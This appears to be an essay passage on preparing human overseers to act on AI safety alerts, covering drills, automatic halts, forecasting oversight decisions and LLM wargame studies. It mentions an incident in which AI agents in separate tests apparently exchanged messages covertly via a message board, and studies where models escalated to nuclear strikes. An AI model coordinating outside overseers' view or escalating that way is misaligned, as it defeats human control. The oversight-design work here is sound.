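In stress exposure training, trainers first explain how stress affects people, then teach ways to cope with it, and finally have trainees practise their task under increasing pressure. In 1996 Teri Saunders and colleagues combined the results of 37 studies of stress inoculation training, a closely related method. The training reduced anxiety about performing (a correlation of about 0.51) more than it improved performance (about 0.30).

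A 2011 Dutch experiment by Arne Nieuwenhuys and Raôul Oudejans is closer to an emergency. In it, 27 police officers shot at an opponent who sometimes fired back with coloured soap cartridges. At first, the officers shot less accurately when the opponent fired back. Those who then practised under fire no longer got worse when shot at, even four months later, while those who practised without that pressure still did.

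For the engineer, trainers could start with a quiet alert, then add a second incident, messages from three teams, and finally a phone call from a research lead who insists the traffic is harmless. Students made better forecasts after watching the horror film, so people might also predict their own behavior better straight after this training, but nobody has tested that on overseers.

An AI company should probably start with ambiguous alerts, though, and add stress later. Nothing in OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident suggests that fear caused the advice on 27 June, and someone who calmly believes nothing is wrong won't use their coping skills.

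Varied scenarios address that problem more directly. Pilots who practised with changing, unpredictable failures did much better in a later emergency than pilots who had known what would fail. *AgentBnB* (Anwar and Liu, 2025) lists predictability among the usual weaknesses of cybersecurity tabletops. Its browser game draws four hidden attack cards at random, and the player has to work out what the attacker did. Only four graduate students tried it, all playing alone, and the quiz was too easy to show much learning, so the study proposes a format without showing that it works.

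### Breaking things on purpose

Some technology companies deliberately break parts of their own live systems to see whether the service and the staff cope. Netflix wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that switches off its servers at random. Netflix ran it during working hours, when engineers were there to help. This limits the disruption, but it also means the test gives little evidence of how the night shift would cope.

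Google's yearly exercises include people as well as machines. Kripa Krishnan, who ran them, said in 2012 that one early exercise required staff to join an emergency conference call, but only one person found the instructions and dialled in. At the next exercise more than 100 people dialled in, and Google learned that the line could hold only 40.

In October 2021, a faulty maintenance command cut Facebook's data centres off from the internet for about six hours. Santosh Janardhan, the head of infrastructure, wrote afterwards that earlier drills, in which staff took whole data centres offline, had helped them restore services without overloading the system. But they had never rehearsed losing the network that connects the data centres. This is the company's own account, and it fits the pilot research, in which practice helped people most with problems similar to those they had practised.

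OpenAI is adding tripwires and automated probes that regularly check whether its security controls work. These test the equipment, but the company could also use them to test on-call staff by letting some of the resulting alerts reach them. It could also check every month that the stop button stops a run. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for both tabletop and operational exercises on AI-specific emergencies such as model theft and compromised training.

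### Relying less on resolve

An if-then plan ties an action to a specific moment, unlike a general intention such as "I'll take suspicious traffic seriously." An example is "If agents in separate tests are exchanging messages, then I'll pause the run and page the security lead." On 27 June, that plan would have applied as soon as the responders identified the message board.

Paschal Sheeran, Olivia Listrom and Peter Gollwitzer combined 642 tests of these plans in a recent meta-analysis. The average benefit ranged from 0.27 to 0.66 standard deviations, depending on whether researchers measured thoughts, feelings or behaviour. This means a randomly chosen person with a plan would do better than a randomly chosen person without one about 58% to 68% of the time. Plans worked better when people wanted to reach the goal, rehearsed the plan and used the if-then wording.

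That is a good result from writing one sentence. But most of this research concerns personal goals, such as exercising or eating better, while an engineer may have to carry out the plan over a senior colleague's objections. The engineer must also notice that the plan's "if" condition has been met.

People with delegated authority don't have to wait for permission. On Toyota's production lines, any worker who sees a fault can pull a cord to call a team leader. If they can't fix the problem before the car reaches a set point, the line stops. The worker only has to report a doubt, not decide whether to stop the line.

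OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts has a similar structure, because unresolved doubt is supposed to lead to a pause. OpenAI also lets the people it pages end the experiments concerned. But doing so can still be awkward, even with permission. Few of the Dutch students who could have reported a dishonest experimenter did so, although they didn't need anyone's approval either.

An automatic halt works even when the engineer is asleep. OpenAI is building one that would wait "a short period of time" for a reply, but it hasn't specified how long. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects something worrying. Between 8 and 13 July, agents exchanged an average of more than 200 messages and files every half-hour. The planned halt covers evaluations, but the first message board appeared during training.

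Acknowledging the page shouldn't be enough to keep the run going, because an engineer might tap "acknowledge" on a phone and fall asleep again. The run should halt unless someone records a decision and a reason. A train's safety pedal failed in a similar way near Waterfall, Australia, in 2003. The pedal should have applied the brakes when the driver stopped holding it in position, but when he had a heart attack, the weight of his legs kept it there. The train derailed and seven people died.

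Too many unnecessary halts would tempt people to switch the system off. By the time the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, its general alarm no longer sounded automatically. Mike Williams, the chief electronics technician, testified that managers didn't want false alarms waking people at three in the morning.

The best protection is to limit how much work each halt destroys. Suppose the engineer's monitors raise five alerts a week and one goes unanswered, triggering an automatic halt. That makes 52 automatic halts a year. If each halt destroys two days of work, the company loses 104 days of computing a year. If the system saves the run first and each halt loses only two hours, the company loses 104 hours. Saving the run also makes it easier for the engineer to stop it voluntarily, because the other team has less reason to be angry.

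Somebody still has to decide when to restart. OpenAI resumed its evaluations on 7 July without understanding what the agents had been doing, and it would have faced the same decision after an automatic halt. A company could require two people to approve a restart, one of whom has no stake in the results.

### Can a language model play the engineer?

Language models can play through a tabletop exercise much faster than people can. The simulated AI-incident tabletop in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* takes less than a minute on an ordinary graphics card, while a small group of people might need twenty minutes or more. A company could run the suspicious-traffic scenario a thousand times overnight. But the results would be a good forecast of what its staff would do only if the model made the same choices as they would, including the bad ones.

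*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with three OpenAI models playing the same simulated US-China crisis. Of the 21 available actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for the more capable GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. When the researchers had a model write out the team's discussion, the simulated players agreed with one another far too readily. Describing them all as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their decisions.

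These models are now old, but newer ones seem to have the same problem. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six recent models the same briefings and options as groups of students in four crisis simulations. In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students 25% to 54% of the time. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. Each decision had three to six options, so random choices would also have matched between 17% and 33% of the time. But only one group of students played each country or organisation, so we don't know how often a second group would have agreed with the first.

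The lack of variety is a particular problem for predicting overseers. If forty simulated engineers all stop the run, the company doesn't learn which of its forty real engineers would let it continue. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) summarises research in which models resemble people on average but become more deterministic as they grow more capable. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) likewise found that people played games about racing to develop AI in more varied ways than the leading models did.

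*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) proposes that models work out roughly what classical game theory would recommend, while people's choices also include a human correction, so models can stand in for people only where this correction is small. If the proposal is right, models will predict people worst where a forecast matters most, because tiredness, embarrassment and habit are part of the correction.

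Model players are also sensitive to details that shouldn't matter. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier studies in which rewording a crisis, or running it again, changed the decision, and some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. In simulations by Kenneth Payne, models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, saw no such escalation until they told one side to settle a border dispute on its own terms. They ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in other ways, so the cause remains unclear.

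Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Shall We Play a Game?*, argue that models are approaching human experts at strategic planning and will one day surpass them. But a model that plans better won't necessarily imitate a tired engineer better, and may well do it worse. An article in Defense One (2025) points out that even expert human role-players differ from the people they represent, and that replacing them with a machine adds further error.

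Models have better uses in an exercise. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) suggests having them write scenarios and injects, answer players' requests for information, and search the notes for moments when people's stated reasons didn't match their decisions. In the classroom simulation by Higgins and colleagues, each AI character has limited knowledge. The network specialist, for instance, can describe unusual outgoing connections but can't confirm who owns an account. A model with similar limits could play the angry research lead in an exercise at three in the morning, when human facilitators are hard to find.

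If the engineer normally asks an AI assistant about alerts, the drill should include that assistant, because its advice is part of what the company needs to test.

### A test for AI overseers

To test how well an exercise predicts conduct, a company first needs a record of what each person expects to do. Before any discussion, 40 on-call engineers could each read several alerts and privately write down how likely they would be to stop the run, how many minutes they would take, and whom they would contact. Someone outside the team would keep the answers hidden from managers so that people don't just write what looks good.

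The company could compare two kinds of exercise by randomly assigning the forty engineers to one or the other. Twenty would talk through the alerts in a meeting, and the other twenty would work through them at their own keyboards with the usual logs and interruptions. Everyone would then make a second forecast. In FeldmanHall and colleagues' experiment, people who went through the whole task with imaginary money behaved much like those with real money, which gives some reason to expect better forecasts from the keyboard group.

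Making a forecast may change what people do later, as it seemed to when students agreed to perform in front of their class. A larger company could check this by giving the same drills to some engineers who haven't made forecasts.

Over the next six months, each engineer would get two unannounced drills at random times. The organisers would have to follow some rules:

- Some alerts should be harmless, or an engineer who stops everything will get a perfect score.
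- Stopping should cost something. A few teams could agree to let the organisers use their real, low-priority runs, without the engineer knowing which.
- Someone who knows about the drill should watch it and cancel it if a real incident begins.
- Afterwards, the organisers should ask whether the engineer suspected a drill.

The last rule matters because many people may suspect a test, as students did in the mouse experiment. If most engineers realize the drills are tests, the drills will be more tiring than a tabletop exercise but no better at predicting what engineers do in a real incident.

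Meanwhile, the company should log every real alert, including near misses, in which agents crossed a boundary but did no serious harm. Each entry would record when the activity began, when the alert went out, when somebody read it, when they decided what to do and when the run stopped. OpenAI has published a minute-by-minute timeline of its agents' actions, but it gives few times for what its staff did. The log must also include harmless alerts and incidents that nobody noticed until later. Without them, the company would know how people responded to the problems they saw but not how many they missed.

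Reviewers who haven't seen the forecasts should then judge whether stopping was right, using only what the engineer could have known at the time. Suppose one engineer's record looks like this.

| | Forecast in March | Drill at 02:50 in June |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | 90% likely to stop the run | Stopped it |
| Delay | 5 minutes | 41 minutes |
| Escalation | Page the security lead | Messaged the other team and paged nobody |

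If the company scored only the choice, it would count this as a success, even though the engineer took eight times as long as predicted and told nobody who could have helped. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes scoring AI exercises partly on how long it takes to assess an alert and how long a compromise lasts, which would reveal the delay.

The Brier score can grade the choices as forecasts. For each event, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the engineer stopped and 0 if they didn't. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the engineer stops and 0.81 if they don't, so lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the keyboard group has a clearly lower average than the meeting group, its exercise gave better forecasts. With twenty people in each group, though, the company would detect only a large difference.

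If the drill ends after an hour and the run is still going, the organisers should record the delay as "more than 60 minutes". Leaving that case out would make the slowest team look faster. The exercise platform that Borchers and colleagues used already timestamps every action and email, so collecting the data isn't difficult.

Executives and regulators would need a different test, because no company will withdraw a popular model for practice. An evaluator could phone them on a Saturday, describe an incident and ask for a decision within 30 minutes. A regulator could check whether a company's test report reaches an official with the power to act, and how long that takes. These drills don't involve lost revenue or lawsuits, so they are better at testing whether leaders can decide quickly than whether they would accept those consequences.

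### Two stops in five incidents

Drills are not real incidents, so the company would eventually want to compare the forecasts with what overseers do in real ones. Suppose overseers say they would stop in 90% of cases, but then stop in only two of five real incidents that all called for a stop.

If 90% were right and the incidents were independent, the chance of so few stops would be:

- exactly two stops: 10 × 0.9² × 0.1³ = 0.0081
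- exactly one stop: 5 × 0.9 × 0.1⁴ = 0.00045
- no stops: 0.1⁵ = 0.00001

The total is 0.00856, or less than 1%, so the company has good reason to think 90% is too high. Forecasting 90% for each of the five incidents also gives an average Brier score of 0.49, about twice as bad as forecasting 50% every time.

But the company still knows very little about the true rate. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 5% to 85%. Overseers who almost never stop could have produced two stops in five by luck, as could those who stop four times out of five. A regulator could conclude that the company's forecast was too optimistic, but not that its staff usually fail to act.

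Even this conclusion depends on the incidents being independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't make the same result more likely in another. Suppose the 90% is an average, with staff stopping 98% of the time in nine months out of ten but only 18% of the time in the tenth, when a release is due. If all five incidents happen in the same month, the chance of two or fewer stops is almost 10%, about eleven times as high as if they were independent. The staff's forecast could be correct on average, and the company might have had its incidents in a bad month.

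Statisticians often express this as an effective number of observations:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of incidents, and ρ (rho) measures how alike their results tend to be, from 0 for independent incidents to 1 for incidents that always turn out the same way. With five incidents and a ρ of 0.5, the effective number is 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.7. Even two independent incidents, one of which ended in a stop, would give an interval from about 1% to 99%, which includes the original 90%.

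Real AI incidents may well be this closely related. OpenAI's decisions on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July concerned the same kind of test at the same company, perhaps with some of the same people on call, and the repair after the second alert affected what happened before the third. Counting them as three independent observations of human oversight would overstate the evidence.

The planned drills would give a much more precise stop rate. If the 40 engineers had 80 drills that called for a stop and stopped in 52, the rate would be 65%. Each engineer would appear twice, so with a ρ of 0.3 the effective sample size would be about 62, and the interval would run from roughly 53% to 77%. That would rule out a 90% stop rate in drills. The rate in real incidents would remain uncertain, because two stops in five is compatible with 65% and with much lower rates.

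An outside body could narrow the range for real incidents by combining logs from several companies, whose staff and release dates differ. The companies would first have to agree on what counts as an alert, a near miss and a stop, and agree to share the cases in which nobody stopped anything.
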